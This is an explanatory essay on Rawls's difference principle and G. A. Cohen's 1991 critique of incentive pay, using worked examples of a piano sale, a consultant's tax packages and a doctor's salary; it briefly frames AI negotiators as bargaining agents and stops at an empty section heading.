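# Cohen's incentives argument and hard bargaining by AI agents under just rules

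## Rawls's difference principle and the freedom to bargain under just rules

The incentive argument, a familiar defence of economic inequality, holds that high pay for talented people is just because it makes them produce more, and the extra production benefits the worst off. Its best-known philosophical setting is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which proposed that social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst off. Rawls expected some incentive pay to pass that test. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1991), G. A. Cohen argued that talented people would not need the extra money if they fully accepted Rawls's principle themselves.

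The dispute extends beyond salaries. Suppose a society has just rules for taxes, property, schools and markets, and someone living under them sells a house, negotiates a wage or settles a supply contract. May she take all she can get? May a lawyer, a broker or an AI negotiator (an AI system that bargains over price or terms for somebody else) do the same on her behalf? If justice is wholly a matter of the rules, the answer to both questions seems to be yes. Anyone who answers no has to explain what justice requires of people beyond following the rules.

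### The difference principle

Rawls sees a society as a scheme of cooperation. Everyone gains from cooperating, but everyone would also like a larger share of the gains, so the members need principles for dividing them. To find these principles, Rawls imagines an "original position" in which people choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their class, their talents or their plans in life, so they can't tailor the principles to their own case. Rawls argues that they would choose two principles.

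Rawls's first principle of justice gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties, such as voting, speech, conscience and personal property, that everyone else can have as well. The second requires that social and economic inequalities be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged (the difference principle) and that positions with higher rewards be open to all under fair equality of opportunity. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so a society may not raise its poorest members' incomes by taking away their vote.

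The difference principle compares whole social arrangements by how well the worst-off group can expect to do over a lifetime. Rawls measures this by an index of "primary goods", the things that any rational person wants whatever else they want, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The table below illustrates the comparison using only income, with invented figures in thousands of dollars a year.

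| Arrangement | Unskilled workers | Entrepreneurs | Under the difference principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 20 | 20 | Falls short: the workers could have 30 |
| Moderate incentives | 30 | 50 | Best: no other row gives the worst off more |
| Steep incentives | 25 | 90 | Unjust: lower top incomes would bring the workers up to 30 |

The principle selects the middle row because it has the highest number in the column for the worst off. An egalitarian who cared only about the gap between the groups would choose equal incomes. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total, would choose steep incentives if the groups were the same size, since 115 is more than 80 or 40. Rawls needs only a way to tell who is at the bottom and whether a change helps them, not an exact measure of how much better off anyone is.

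Rawls also ranks arrangements that fall short of the best one. Suppose entrepreneurs had 40 and workers 26, and further incentives could still raise both. Rawls would call that scheme just throughout, though not the best just arrangement. He considers overly steep incentives a worse fault, because they benefit the rich by making the poor worse off.

An obvious objection is that the principle lets trivial changes for the poor decide enormous ones for the rich. The rich may gain a billion dollars if the poor gain a penny, but not if the poor lose one. Rawls replies that such choices do not come up once the rest of the theory is in force. He predicts that when education is open to all, more people will acquire skills that used to be scarce, and the extra pay for those skills will fall. Rawls offers no data for this prediction, but it matters here because it implies that just rules would already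 take away much of the bargaining power that talented people now have.

Rawls's wording of the principle is somewhat loose. Some of his formulations allow only inequalities that help the worst off, while others seem to allow any that don't harm them. Only the latter would allow a change that gives entrepreneurs another 10 and leaves the workers where they were. Cohen noticed this, and also that it is unclear whether the principle requires helpful inequalities or only permits them. He adopted the more generous version, which permits harmless inequalities, but added that his criticism needs only what every version shares, which is that the principle permits inequalities that help the worst off and forbids those that harm them.

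### What the rules do and what people do

Rawls applies his two principles to what he calls the basic structure, meaning a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law, markets and taxes, taken as one system. David Reidy (2015), in *Basic structure of society*, similarly calls it the institutional background within which individuals and associations interact. Rawls starts with these institutions because they shape people's prospects from birth, before anyone has done anything to deserve more or less.

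Rawls also works mostly with an idealized case, the well-ordered society. Its members all accept the same principles of justice, its main institutions satisfy those principles, and everyone knows both of these things. The members have a sense of justice, by which Rawls means an effective desire to comply with the rules and to give one another what the rules entitle them to. Cohen's objection is strongest in this setting because it concerns people who are supposed to believe in the difference principle.

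Rawls argues that a just basic structure produces just incomes through "pure procedural justice", which he explains by comparing three cases. When one person cuts a cake and takes the last slice, a standard of fair division exists before the cake is cut, and the procedure reliably meets it. A criminal trial also has a standard of success, convicting all and only the guilty, but it sometimes fails to meet it. A series of fair bets has no separate standard for the outcome, so whatever cash each gambler ends up with is fair, as long as the odds were fair, everyone joined in freely and nobody cheated.

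Rawls wants incomes to be fair in the same way as the gamblers' cash. Government keeps markets competitive and resources employed, spreads property through taxation, pays for education and guarantees a social minimum. Against that background people take jobs, start firms and strike deals, and the resulting incomes are fair whatever they turn out to be, at least within a certain range. If the worst off still have less than they could, the remedy is to adjust the institutions, for instance by raising the social minimum. Rawls calls it a mistake to demand that each transaction be just in itself. He says a great practical advantage of his approach is that nobody has to track the endless changes in who has what.

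Under this division of labour, institutions are meant to keep the overall distribution just, and people are free to pursue their own ends within them. Rawls holds that everyone must still support and comply with just institutions, and that those who willingly accept the benefits of a fair scheme must do their part as its rules define it. He also lists duties that people owe each other whatever their institutions, such as helping someone in serious need when one can do so with little loss to oneself. None of these duties, as he states them, obliges a seller to accept less than a buyer is willing to pay.

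### A sale in numbers

This leaves much to the bargainers. For example, Maria wants to sell a piano but would rather keep it than take less than $600. Tom would pay up to $1,000 for it before looking elsewhere. These figures are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. The $400 difference is the bargaining surplus. Any price from $600 to $1,000 leaves both at least as well off as no sale, and the price they agree on divides the surplus.

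Maria dislikes haggling, so she sends her brother. She is now the principal, the person for whom an agent acts. If her brother settles at $800, Maria and Tom each gain $200. Suppose instead he learns that Tom needs the piano by Saturday and, without saying anything false, refuses to go below $980. Maria then gains $380 and Tom gains $20. The brother's firmness has not increased the surplus, which is still $400. If he had insisted on $1,050, Tom would have left and the whole surplus would have been lost.

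On Rawls's account, the brother's $980 bargain is not a social injustice if the surrounding institutions are just. But when Rawls limits his subject to the basic structure, he warns that principles suited to it may not settle whether voluntary cooperative arrangements or procedures for making contracts are fair. He leaves open what other principles might govern them. A hard bargainer can therefore cite Rawls to argue that a lopsided price is no evidence of unjust institutions, but not to show that the bargain itself is fair.

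The basic structure also affects a bargain before it begins, because it helps to set the reservation prices. A worker with savings and a guaranteed minimum income can turn down an offer that a destitute worker would have to accept. Rawls later gave this side of his view more weight. In a preface dated 1990 to the revised *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) contrasted a welfare state, which tops up the incomes of those who have lost out, with a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and skills widely from the start. He thought the difference principle showed its full force only in a property-owning democracy or a liberal socialist society, where he described it as a principle of reciprocity among free and equal citizens. He also conceded there that the case for the difference principle is less evident than the case for equal liberty and fair opportunity.

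### Incentive pay and fraternity

A salary is also a price, and talented people bargain over theirs. Rawls takes the case of entrepreneurs, who start life with better prospects than unskilled workers. The difference principle permits this inequality only if lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers even worse off. Rawls suggests that it might, because the hope of greater rewards encourages entrepreneurs to make the economy more efficient and speed up innovation, and the benefits eventually reach the people at the bottom. He declines to say how far this is true, and claims only that anyone defending such inequalities has to show something of this sort.

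Elsewhere Rawls says that higher pay covers the costs of training, encourages people to learn, and draws ability to where it does the most good. He does not regard it as a reward for moral worth, since nobody deserves their native talents and a singer does not become a worse person when her voice goes out of fashion. His list of purposes does not distinguish between two kinds of payment. Some of the money makes up for a real burden, such as years spent in training, while some only persuades a person to pick one job over another that she would have liked about as much or a little more. Similarly, in the piano sale, Maria did not need any of Tom's money above $600 to part with the piano.

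Rawls bases his argument for allowing incentives on the original position. People behind the veil of ignorance begin with an equal division, because none can expect more than an equal share and none has reason to accept less. They then see that some inequalities would draw out more productive work and leave everybody better off. Rawls assumes that they take no interest in one another's interests, so they have "no grounds for complaining of one another's motives" and accept the inequalities. He grants that one might think individuals should ideally want to serve one another.

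This does not quite justify the entrepreneur's hard bargaining. The people who have no grounds for complaint are imaginary parties choosing principles, and a few pages earlier Rawls warned against confusing their motives with those of people in everyday life who accept the principles and have a sense of justice. Later in the book he does discuss everyday motives, and assumes that everyone accepts self-interested motivation as proper when it is "duly regulated by a sense of justice". If "regulated" means that people obey just rules while pursuing their own gain, the entrepreneur may bargain as hard as she likes. But if it means that the aim of helping the worst off must also guide her own choices, she would have to justify driving a hard bargain.

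Rawls's remarks on fraternity favour the more demanding sense. He observes that democratic theory has neglected fraternity compared with liberty and equality, because fraternity seems to require warm feelings that strangers cannot have for one another. He thinks the difference principle gives fraternity a definite meaning: people do not want to be better off than others unless this also helps those who have less. His model is the family, whose members commonly do not want to gain unless the rest gain too. He also describes the difference principle as an agreement to treat the distribution of natural talents as a common asset.

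Someone who wanted what Rawls describes here would seem to have no use for an incentive. Look again at the table. Moderate incentives beat equal incomes because entrepreneurs work harder for 50 than for 20. If they worked just as hard without the higher pay, the same total of 80 would give each group 40, and the workers would have 10 more than in the row that the difference principle selects. The table has no such row because it takes the entrepreneurs' attitude as given. Cohen objected to exactly that. The worst off benefit from incentives, he wrote, only because the better off would in effect go on strike without them, and the better off could change their minds. (He later distinguished a strict reading of the difference principle from a lax one on this very point.)

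A defender of Rawls can find some support in the same passage on fraternity. Rawls adds that the better off are willing to have their advantages only under a scheme that benefits the less fortunate. Perhaps, then, an entrepreneur shows enough fraternity by voting for such a scheme and paying her taxes under it, whatever she asks for in a salary negotiation. The text allows this reading, but it fits the comparison with the family rather badly, since few people would consider a brother fraternal if he helped his family only at the highest price they would pay, however fair the household rules.

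In the opening note of his lectures, Cohen credits three articles on Rawls with anticipating some of his argument: Thomas Grey's "The First Virtue" (1973), Jan Narveson's "A Puzzle about Economic Justice in Rawls' Theory" (1976) and Joseph Carens's "Rights and Duties in an Egalitarian Society" (1986). Grey's article came out in the *Stanford Law Review* in January 1973, seventeen months after the date on Rawls's preface.

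## Cohen's 1991 lectures: talented people who argue for their own incentives

Cohen gave his lectures at Stanford in May 1991, and he approached Rawls by way of a British budget. In March 1988 Nigel Lawson, Margaret Thatcher's finance minister, had cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Some defenders of such cuts held that the rich are entitled to whatever they produce or receive in voluntary trade. Others held that inequality makes the economy grow and so adds to total happiness. Rawls and his followers reject both principles. But the political right also used the incentive argument, and Rawls's followers accept its moral premise. Applied to the tax cut, it runs roughly as follows:

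- Moral premise: an economic inequality is justified if it makes the worst off materially better off.
- Factual premise: talented rich people produce more at a top rate of 40 percent than at 60, and their extra output leaves the worst off materially better off.
- Conclusion: the top rate should not go back up to 60 percent.

Cohen does not dispute the factual premise. He allows that the extra effort might help the poor by creating jobs or by bringing in more tax to redistribute. If tax were the only route, the premise would be bold, because the state collects less at 60 percent than at 40 only if the income taxed at the top rate shrinks by more than a third. Cohen considers only pay for skilled work, not returns on capital, so his criticism would also apply to a market socialist economy. He does not object to incentives that get people out of a poverty trap or into particularly unpleasant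 jobs, since those need not create inequality.

In a later lecture, *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen explained that the "talented" need only command a high salary and vary their output according to how high it is. They may owe that position to luck or cunning rather than talent.

### The kidnapper and the interpersonal test

Cohen asks what happens to an argument when particular people use it. A man whose car is being repaired can complain to a friend about the hours he now spends on buses, but the same complaint sounds feeble when he makes it to a passenger who has no car and rides the bus every day. The incentive argument is a narrower case, in which the speaker is one of the people whose choices make one of its premises true.

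Cohen's dramatic example is a kidnapper's argument for ransom. Children should be with their parents; this kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay him; so the parents should pay. The argument is often sound, and a family friend could offer it in good conscience. The kidnapper disgraces himself by offering the same argument, because he is the one who makes it true that the parents must pay. Vrousalis (2012), in *Jazz Bands, Camping Trips and Decommodification*, distinguishes making the premise true from voicing the argument. Cohen thinks the main wrong is making the premise true. Voicing the argument may even help the parents, if they did not yet know how to get their child back, but the kidnapper ought still to be ashamed to voice it. Cohen borrows only the structure of the case and does not put high earners on a moral level with kidnappers.

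Governments often choose a policy because of how some group will respond to it, and the policy may well be right given that response. Cohen calls the policy's justification "comprehensive" only if the group is also justified in responding that way. Prison sentences that deter burglars have no comprehensive justification, but that is the burglars' fault and doesn't count against the sentences.

The interpersonal test is used to check whether an argument provides a comprehensive justification of a policy. One imagines any member of society making the argument to any other member and asks whether it still justifies the policy. Cohen is interested in cases where the argument fails because the speaker cannot meet a demand for justification that other speakers would not face. A justificatory community is a group of people who expect comprehensive justification from one another, even if they do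 not always get it.

Two British examples show why membership in a society matters. The governments of Harold Wilson, prime minister in the 1960s and 1970s, defended some economic policies by pointing to what Swiss bankers would otherwise do. Nobody thought the government should ask those bankers to justify themselves, because they were foreigners. British academics who want higher pay, however, belong to the society they are addressing. They argue that academics will otherwise leave for better salaries abroad, and Cohen observes that even those who are tempted to leave tend to say "academics will go" rather than "we'll go". By using the third person, they avoid the question of whether they ought to leave. Cohen says that people who refuse such questions because they think they owe no answer are asking the rest of society to treat them like Martians, whose behaviour others predict and plan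 around.

Cohen's case against the incentive argument has four steps. First, the talented rich cannot justify making its factual premise true. Second, they therefore cannot use the argument to justify inequality. Third, it therefore cannot serve as a justification within a community that includes them. Fourth, anyone else who uses it is therefore describing a society in which rich and poor do not form a community, at least in economic matters.

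How much this matters depends on whether citizens should form a justificatory community. Commenting on a post by Bertram (2009), *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)*, the philosopher Jon Mandle denied that liberal democracies are such communities or ought to be. He wrote that he owes his wife an account of how he divides his time between work and family, but doesn't owe his fellow citizens one. Ingrid Robeyns disagreed. She thought that someone who uses public services and could contribute to them, but contributes nothing, does owe the others an explanation. Mandle conceded that this might be so in extreme cases, but not for every preference that bears on public policy.

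Cohen leaves open how far a community extends. He asserts without argument that a society is less democratic if its members make policy in light of conduct that some of them cannot justify to the rest. A reader who does not share that ideal can accept all four steps without discomfort.

### Unable or unwilling

The kidnapper plainly chooses to keep the child, but high earners would have a good defence if they were unable to work as hard at a 60 percent tax rate as at 40 percent. Cohen therefore has to show that they are able to.

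Cohen argues that an executive who needs expensive rest between demanding days could still afford it after a 60 percent tax. A more serious suggestion is that high earners need the prospect of the money to motivate them, whether or not they need what it buys. Cohen sees a little truth in this, because people who think their pay is too low can become morose and work badly, whatever they resolve to do. But he attributes this to habit and to their belief that they have a right to high pay. Habits can change, if not within a person's lifetime then through the education of the next generation. And the incentives argument is supposed to work without assuming a right to high pay, so it can't rely on people's belief that they have one.

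Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher who took part in the seminar after the lectures, objected that money might draw out effort that nothing else would. Some runners, he noted, achieve their best times only against competitors, and willpower cannot replace the competition. Scheffler thought that a full answer would need "at least the rudiments of a serious psychology of egalitarianism". Cohen accepted the criticism. He wrote that if the research contradicted him, equality might still be a value but could not be a policy goal without modification.

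Cohen did offer two points in his own defense. First, Scheffler's examples are of people who want to do well or to outdo others, which suggests that great effort is possible without great pay. Second, the relevant strain is that of accepting a modest salary when everyone in a similar position does too, which is much less demanding than being a lone moral hero. Cohen then set the objection aside and admitted that part of his case remained unproven. This is a substantial admission, because the rest of his argument applies only to people who could work as hard and won't.

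Another commenter on Bertram's post, Matt Steinglass, compared the rich to a sober alcoholic who wants his wife not to buy wine because he knows he would drink it. The alcoholic is predicting his own behaviour, and nobody would call that blackmail. But the comparison is not close, because the alcoholic wants help in doing what he thinks is right, while the high earner wants to keep money that, on Cohen's view, she should be able to work without.

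The distinction between "can't" and "won't" may also have consequences that egalitarians dislike. *Get a Job and Pay Your Taxes*, an essay on Cohen and Estlund, argues that if unwillingness does not excuse the rich, it does not excuse the poor either, and that most poor adults in the developed West are obliged to find jobs and avoid needing welfare. Consistency requires asking both groups whether their unwillingness excuses them, but their answers may differ, since Cohen's complaint is about people who would still be much better off than others if they did what he asks.

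### Three packages and three kinds of high earner

Suppose that high earners could keep working as hard after a tax rise. Cohen compares three packages of work and tax, which the table illustrates with invented figures. Ann, a consultant, has £90,000 a year of income taxed at the top rate, which would fall to £50,000 if she worked less. The money columns are in thousands of pounds and leave out her income taxed at lower rates.

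| Package | Tax paid | Ann keeps | Her ranking, standard case | Her ranking, bluff case | Her ranking, special burden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort at 60 percent | 54 | 36 | Last | Second | Last |
| Full effort at 40 percent | 36 | 54 | First | First | First |
| Reduced effort at 60 percent | 30 | 20 | Second | Last | Second |

The rows run from best to worst for the poor. Cohen shows that in all three cases Ann must prefer full effort at a 40 percent tax rate to reduced effort at 60. She could already work less at 40 percent, but she chooses not to. She would also rather work less at 40 percent than at 60, because she would keep more money for the same work. The cases differ in what she would do after a tax rise, and in how she would fare if she kept working as before.

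In the standard case she would cut back, because the extra £16,000 would not be worth the extra work to her. Yet if she kept working at full effort, she would still be much better off than most people. Cohen means to criticize only this case.

In the special burden case she ranks the packages in the same order, but full effort at 60 percent would leave her worse off than other people. Cohen's example is overworked surgeons whose lives would be miserable without the money. He sets such cases aside because the high pay makes up for a hardship, so it brings the surgeons closer to equality with others once the comparison includes what people have to do for their income. He also thinks the case is uncommon, since jobs that demand talent are on the whole more satisfying than others.

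Mandle called this something of a cheat, because most of the discussion is about income and the measure seems to change as soon as an inequality of income looks justified. Bertram replied that anyone sharing out tasks in a family considers how unpleasant each person finds them. That seems a fair answer, although parents can tell which chores their children dislike much more easily than anyone can tell how tiring a stranger finds her job.

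In the bluff case, Ann says she would work less after a tax rise, but she would go on as before. The factual premise is false in her case, and since Cohen has agreed not to question that premise, he leaves her out too. A similar distinction matters for ordinary bargaining. Thomas (2005), in *The Permissibility of Prerogative Grounded Incentives in Liberal Egalitarianism*, quotes two examples from another philosopher, Joshua Cohen. One doctor would rather write fiction and will not practise medicine for less than $100,000. Another would happily practise for $30,000, but knows that employers will pay more and bargains for it. Joshua Cohen thought the bargaining doctor very important in the real world, but thought the philosophical problem lay in the case of the would-be novelist.

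The bargaining doctor resembles Ann in the bluff case, and so does Maria's brother, who held out for $980 for a piano that Maria would have sold for $600. G. A. Cohen sets bluffers aside, but this does not mean that he approves of them. They would supply the same work, or the same piano, for less, so the extra money produces nothing more for anyone. The incentive argument therefore does not defend them, even if all his objections to it are wrong.

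### Two charges against the rich

In the standard case, Cohen imagines a group of managers and professionals addressing low-paid workers, the unemployed and people who live on state welfare. They say that policy should make their listeners better off. If the top tax rate rises to 60 percent, they argue, they will work less and their listeners will be worse off, so the rate should stay where it is. A listener asks why they would work less, since they would still be far richer than he is if they kept working as they do now. They cannot reply that the inequality is necessary to help the poor, because they themselves make it necessary. Cohen's main charge is that the rich cannot justify making the argument's factual premise true.

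The managers might protest that they are not threatening anybody. Some philosophers distinguish a threat from a warning, which states what the speaker would do even if saying so gave her no leverage. In the standard case the managers would prefer to work less, so they are only giving a warning. Cohen accepts the distinction but thinks it does not help them, because a kidnapper who is fond of children and would rather keep the child than return it unpaid is also only giving a warning. *Incentives, Offers, and Community* (2017) raises an objection somewhat like the managers', that society may offer extra pay to people who have not demanded it.

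They might also say that the extra work would not be worth their while, and that the poor would feel the same in their place. This reply comes from Scheffler, and Cohen grants it some force. But a poor man can answer that neither side knows how he would behave if he were rich, that some rich people do not take all the market will give them, and that he hopes he would be one of them. And what people in a certain position usually do may be wrong, so a slave need not be impressed when his master says that the slave would also have kept slaves if he had been born a master.

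Without the appeal to what others would do, the reply is only that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent. Cohen agrees that people have this prerogative, but doubts that it justifies a gap as large as the one between luxury and want in Britain. He concedes that this answer does not work for Rawls's just society, where the gap would be smaller. The prerogative later became central to Estlund's criticism of Cohen.

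Cohen's other charge is incoherence. The more sincerely the managers believe that policy should help the worst off, the less willing they should be to make the worst off poorer by working less. He compares them to the kidnappers in the film *Ruthless People*, who are outraged when a husband shows no wish to ransom his wife. In a footnote he explains how the two charges differ. Suppose the kidnapper drops the principle that children should be with their parents and says instead that parents should pay to recover kidnapped children. He can now keep the child without violating his own principle, but he is no more justified in doing so. The managers could likewise say only that the poor should vote for whatever serves their interests. Their position would then be coherent, but they would still have no answer for the man who asked why they would work less.

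Holbo (2009), in *Justice For We But Not For Me!*, compares the incoherence to Moore's paradox. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" may be true of a person who cannot sincerely say it. Holbo suggests that the difference principle may likewise be true even though many well-off people cannot sincerely affirm it. The comparison is helpful but makes the charge look stronger than it is, because people do sincerely say that they ought to do something but know they won't. One commenter on Holbo's post mentioned a smoker who opposes a cut in cigarette taxes because he would then smoke more, and another pointed out that the spirit may be willing but the flesh weak. Managers who spoke about their work in this way would be coherent, but admitting a weakness would not justify what they do.

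Neither charge applies if the rich claim to deserve their high pay or to be entitled to it. If the managers add that they own their labour and may ask any price for it, they can tell the poor man that they would work less because they have a right to. They can also consistently want policy to help the worst off while believing that their own rights limit what they must do for them. Cohen rejects such claims but does not try to refute them in these lectures, where he attacks what he calls the "naked" use of the incentive argument, made without their support. The rich can therefore answer both charges, but they lose an advantage of the argument, which advocates often recommend precisely because it avoids controversial claims about who deserves what. Rawls cannot give this answer, since he does not accept desert or entitlement as a basic justification of inequality.

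### Choices that people describe as facts

The kidnapper makes his premise true by himself, whereas no single executive does. If one executive worked as hard as ever after a tax rise, the poor would hardly notice. Cohen replies with a large band of kidnappers, any one of whom could drop out without freeing the child. Suppose a member of the band tells the parents that paying "us" is the only way to get their child back. The fact that the others could manage without him does not justify him. He may be less responsible than a lone kidnapper, but he cannot say that the result has nothing to do with him. Cohen adds that he is mainly interested in whether the argument works, and only secondarily in how much to blame the rich.

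The large number of rich people helps explain how decent people can come to use the argument. Cohen describes a rich man in his living room who explains, in the detached manner of a sociologist, why the poor should vote against higher taxes on the rich. If a poor man objects that the rich should not demand so much, a bystander can truthfully answer that they do demand it and that this has nothing to do with him. The rich man cannot say the same, because he is one of them. Cohen thinks the rich man is treating his own decisions as though they were part of the course of nature. A lone kidnapper would have to be mad to say that he was sorry, but the fact was that he would not release the child without the money. The rich man need not be mad to talk this way, because his own choice is hard to notice among millions like it.

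Bertram is less sure that the rich man is making a mistake. In a society of many millions, it does not seem obviously wrong to treat findings about effort and reward as facts beyond one's control, and it might be too much to ask one talented person to make large sacrifices when others in the same position make none. He expects Cohen to answer that this takes everyone else's attitudes as given, which may be out of place in a theory of an ideally just society. Bertram's doubt has some force for Britain in 1988, but it is better as an excuse for one person who takes the going rate than as a justification that talented people as a group could offer to the poor.

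Cohen accepts that the poor, by contrast, can reasonably treat the intentions of the rich as a fact and vote for the lower tax. He insists only that they may also refuse, even if refusing leaves them worse off, as strikers sometimes hold out for longer than any pay rise could be worth. It can be rational to be angry with people who stand in the way, though not with a mountain, because people can be asked for their reasons. A talented person can use the argument without embarrassment if she adds that she herself would work just as hard after the tax rise.

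People who cannot add this may still not be acting unjustly. Sean Aas, also commenting on Bertram's post, observed that the argument shows at most that demanding incentives is incompatible with justificatory community. To conclude that the demand is unjust, one would have to show that justice requires such a community. Vrousalis likewise treats justice and community as separate grounds for criticizing incentives, and finds Cohen ambivalent about how they are related. In a 2009 book, Cohen himself described a man who became rich without any injustice and who cannot complain to a poorer man, who rides the bus regularly, about having to take it for one day. Cohen saw a lack of community between the two, but no injustice.

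## Cohen's charge that just citizens would not demand incentives, 1991 to 1997

Cohen's case against the tax cut did not settle whether the managers were unjust or had only failed to treat the poor as members of their community. In the last part of his 1991 lectures, he turned from British politics to Rawls and argued that talented people who demand incentives act unjustly by the standard of Rawls's own difference principle. If he is right, a just society would have little of the inequality that Rawls expected.

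### The strict and lax readings

Cohen's argument depends on what it means for an inequality to be "necessary" to help the worst off. Suppose a hospital can recruit a surgeon only by paying her five times the average wage. She may be unable to do the work for less, or she may be able but unwilling. On the strict reading of the difference principle, an inequality is just only if it is necessary whatever people choose to do, so her high pay is just only if she is unable to work for less. On the lax reading, her unwillingness is enough to justify it.

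A society can satisfy the lax reading even if nobody considers the worst off when deciding how much to work or what pay to seek. Everyone takes what they can get in the market, and the government picks the taxes that leave the worst off with the most, given how everyone will respond. In *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen describes this as a tax game that the state plays against its citizens. The same people vote for taxes that help the poor and then, as earners, work less if the taxes are too high.

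Cohen thinks that just citizens would have to hold the strict reading. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. In a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the difference principle and acts from it in daily life.
2. According to the principle, an inequality is unjust if the worst off could do better without it.
3. Talented people in the standard case could work just as productively without special rewards, and they would suffer no hardship by it.
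4. The worst off would then do better. The rewards are therefore necessary only because talented people refuse to work as hard without them.
5. People who want their own conduct to be just by the difference principle cannot defend an inequality by citing their own refusal, because they could stop refusing.
6. So they would not demand the rewards, and the only inequalities left would be those that the strict reading permits.

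The argument does not apply to any talented people who do not accept the difference principle, but such people also do not live in a just society as Rawls defines it. A government may still use the lax reading to decide how much to tax them, just as Wilson's governments took account of the Swiss bankers.

Cohen's argument depends largely on what it means to act from the principle in daily life. A surgeon who votes for redistribution and pays her taxes acts from it in one sense, but Cohen collects passages in which Rawls seems to expect more of her. Rawls writes, for example, that citizens show respect for one another by "abstaining from the exploitation of the contingencies of nature and social circumstance". A surgeon who charges as much as her rare talents allow appears to exploit one of those contingencies. Some readers objected that Rawls was describing only how people choose their constitution.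 Cohen answered that people behind the veil of ignorance don't know their own talents, so at that stage they have no advantage to abstain from exploiting.

The lax reading also fits badly with what Rawls and his followers say about the dignity of the worst off. Joshua Cohen, a strong supporter of the difference principle, compared it with an arrangement that guarantees everyone a basic minimum and leaves the rest to the market. He wrote that the worst-off person under that arrangement knows that she could do better if richer people gave up some of their advantages, and that they keep them anyway. G. A. Cohen pointed out that she would know the same thing in a society governed by the lax reading.

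Rawls had described incentives less favourably in his early essay "Justice as Fairness", where he said that members of a society might look upon unequal rewards as "concessions to human nature". He left the phrase out of the matching paragraph in *A Theory of Justice*. In *Justice Incentives and Selfishness*, Cohen argues that the earlier wording was more accurate, because a concession to human nature may be unavoidable without being just.

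Cohen uses a family to test Rawls's claim that the difference principle expresses fraternity. Two brothers live in New York, where the better-off brother has a benefit level of 6 and the worse-off brother has 5. In Chicago they would have 10 and 6, and in Boston 8 and 7. If fraternity only forbids the better-off brother to gain unless the other gains something, he may propose Chicago, but Cohen remarks that this is a thin kind of fraternity. If it requires him to do the best he can for his brother, he must propose Boston. If the brothers could share their benefits freely, Cohen says, the result would be equality. They could, for instance, move to Chicago and have 8 each.

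### The doctor's salary

Cohen's main example is a doctor who can get a hospital post at £40,000 a year. The doctor believes that about £15,000 would cover what he strictly needs to do the job and make up for its special burdens. He also says that justice forbids inequalities that harm the badly off, and that he is resolved to act justly. Cohen asks how he can say this with a straight face unless he offers to work for £15,000 and releases the other £25,000 for the benefit of society.

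The doctor could answer that he cares about the poor but need not devote his whole life to them. He could add that the government rightly taxes him for their sake, and that he may look after himself with what remains. Most people would find this reasonable. Cohen accepts that people may sometimes favour themselves, but he rejects the doctor's answer as a defence of the lax reading.

Cohen first rules out reading the doctor's answer as a confession of weakness, since the doctor claims to be acting justly. In another lecture, *Political Philosophy and Personal Behavior*, Cohen says it is easy to do what one believes to be wrong, and he accepts that a rich man may sincerely believe in equality but fail to live up to it. He is puzzled by rich egalitarians who think they *are* living up to it. The doctor makes the same kind of claim, so he has to show that his salary is just, not merely forgivable.

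He must therefore mean that justice is itself a compromise between self-interest and the needs of the worst off. Cohen replies that the lax reading would produce that compromise only by luck. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fair compromise would let a doctor keep £25,000. If the doctor loves medicine and would carry on at almost any tax rate, a government that follows the lax reading might leave him only £18,000, and he could fairly complain. But if he would give up medicine for anything less than £35,000, the government would have to let him keep that much, which is more than his fair share. His income would depend on how readily he would withdraw his work, which has nothing to do with how much self-interest a just person may indulge.

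This seems right, but it shows only that a person who believes in the compromise should not call his belief the lax difference principle, not that the compromise is mistaken. Cohen mentions in a footnote that one could combine the strict reading with a personal prerogative, and says only that this would modify the difference principle rather than interpret it. A defender of incentives might be happy to modify it, and Estlund later took advantage of this.

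The doctor might also say that his £25,000, spread over millions of poor people, would not noticeably help anyone. Cohen answers that the money could go to a few people, and that the same excuse would exempt any single person from income tax. In any case, he is asking how talented people in general would behave in a just society. If they all took modest salaries, each would know that together they were making a very large difference.

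### What an egalitarian ethos would do

No government can put the strict reading into effect by itself. The tax authority knows that the doctor earns £40,000, but not that he could manage on £15,000, and a colleague on the same salary may have a far more exhausting job. If the government took everything above £15,000 from both of them, they might cut their hours or leave medicine. Economists have studied whether rules can be "incentive-compatible", so that people who pursue their own gain under them still produce the result the rule-maker wants. Cohen concludes from this work that no economic rules could perfectly serve the worst off if people pursue their own gain.

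Cohen says in *Justice Incentives and Selfishness* that as a young Marxist he believed the right social structure could secure equality even among selfish people. By the time of that lecture, he had come to believe that a just society also needs an egalitarian ethos, meaning shared attitudes that lead people to restrain their self-interest for the sake of the worst off. Doctors with this ethos would not expect the salaries that their scarcity would let them command. If asked why they worked for the pay they got, they would mention equality.

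Cohen imagines that people would absorb certain principles and normally live by them without reflection, as a person joins the back of a queue without calculating how much time she saves the people in front. They would not stop to think about the poor before every economic decision. He says that constantly having to consult rules would severely compromise liberty, and that nobody could write rules whose observance others could always check.

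But joining a queue is easy because everyone can see where it ends. The doctor has to judge how great his needs and burdens are, and Cohen admits that it is difficult to tell how much a given person enjoys his work. Two conscientious doctors could arrive at £15,000 and £25,000 for the same post. An ethos might still rule out £40,000 for both, but it would leave a wide range of salaries at which no one, including the doctors, could be sure that they had complied. Andrew Williams based his 1998 reply on this difficulty.

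Cohen's argument for an ethos allows that people can sometimes follow rules in good faith without aiming at the rules' purpose. In competitive sport, for example, players may try as hard as they like to win. He would ask people only to obey economic rules if universal self-seeking under those rules would leave the worst off as well off as any other behaviour could. So anyone who defends hard bargaining by comparing the market to a game needs to show that the rules of the market are that good, and Cohen thinks they can't be.

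The ethos also would not require people to split every bargaining surplus evenly. The difference principle is about the worst off in society, who may be the buyer, the seller or neither. If Tom is rich and Maria is poor, a price of $980 for the piano may serve the principle better than $800. The doctor's case is clearer because he is bargaining with a hospital that could spend the money on people who have much less than he does.

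### Incentives as damage limitation

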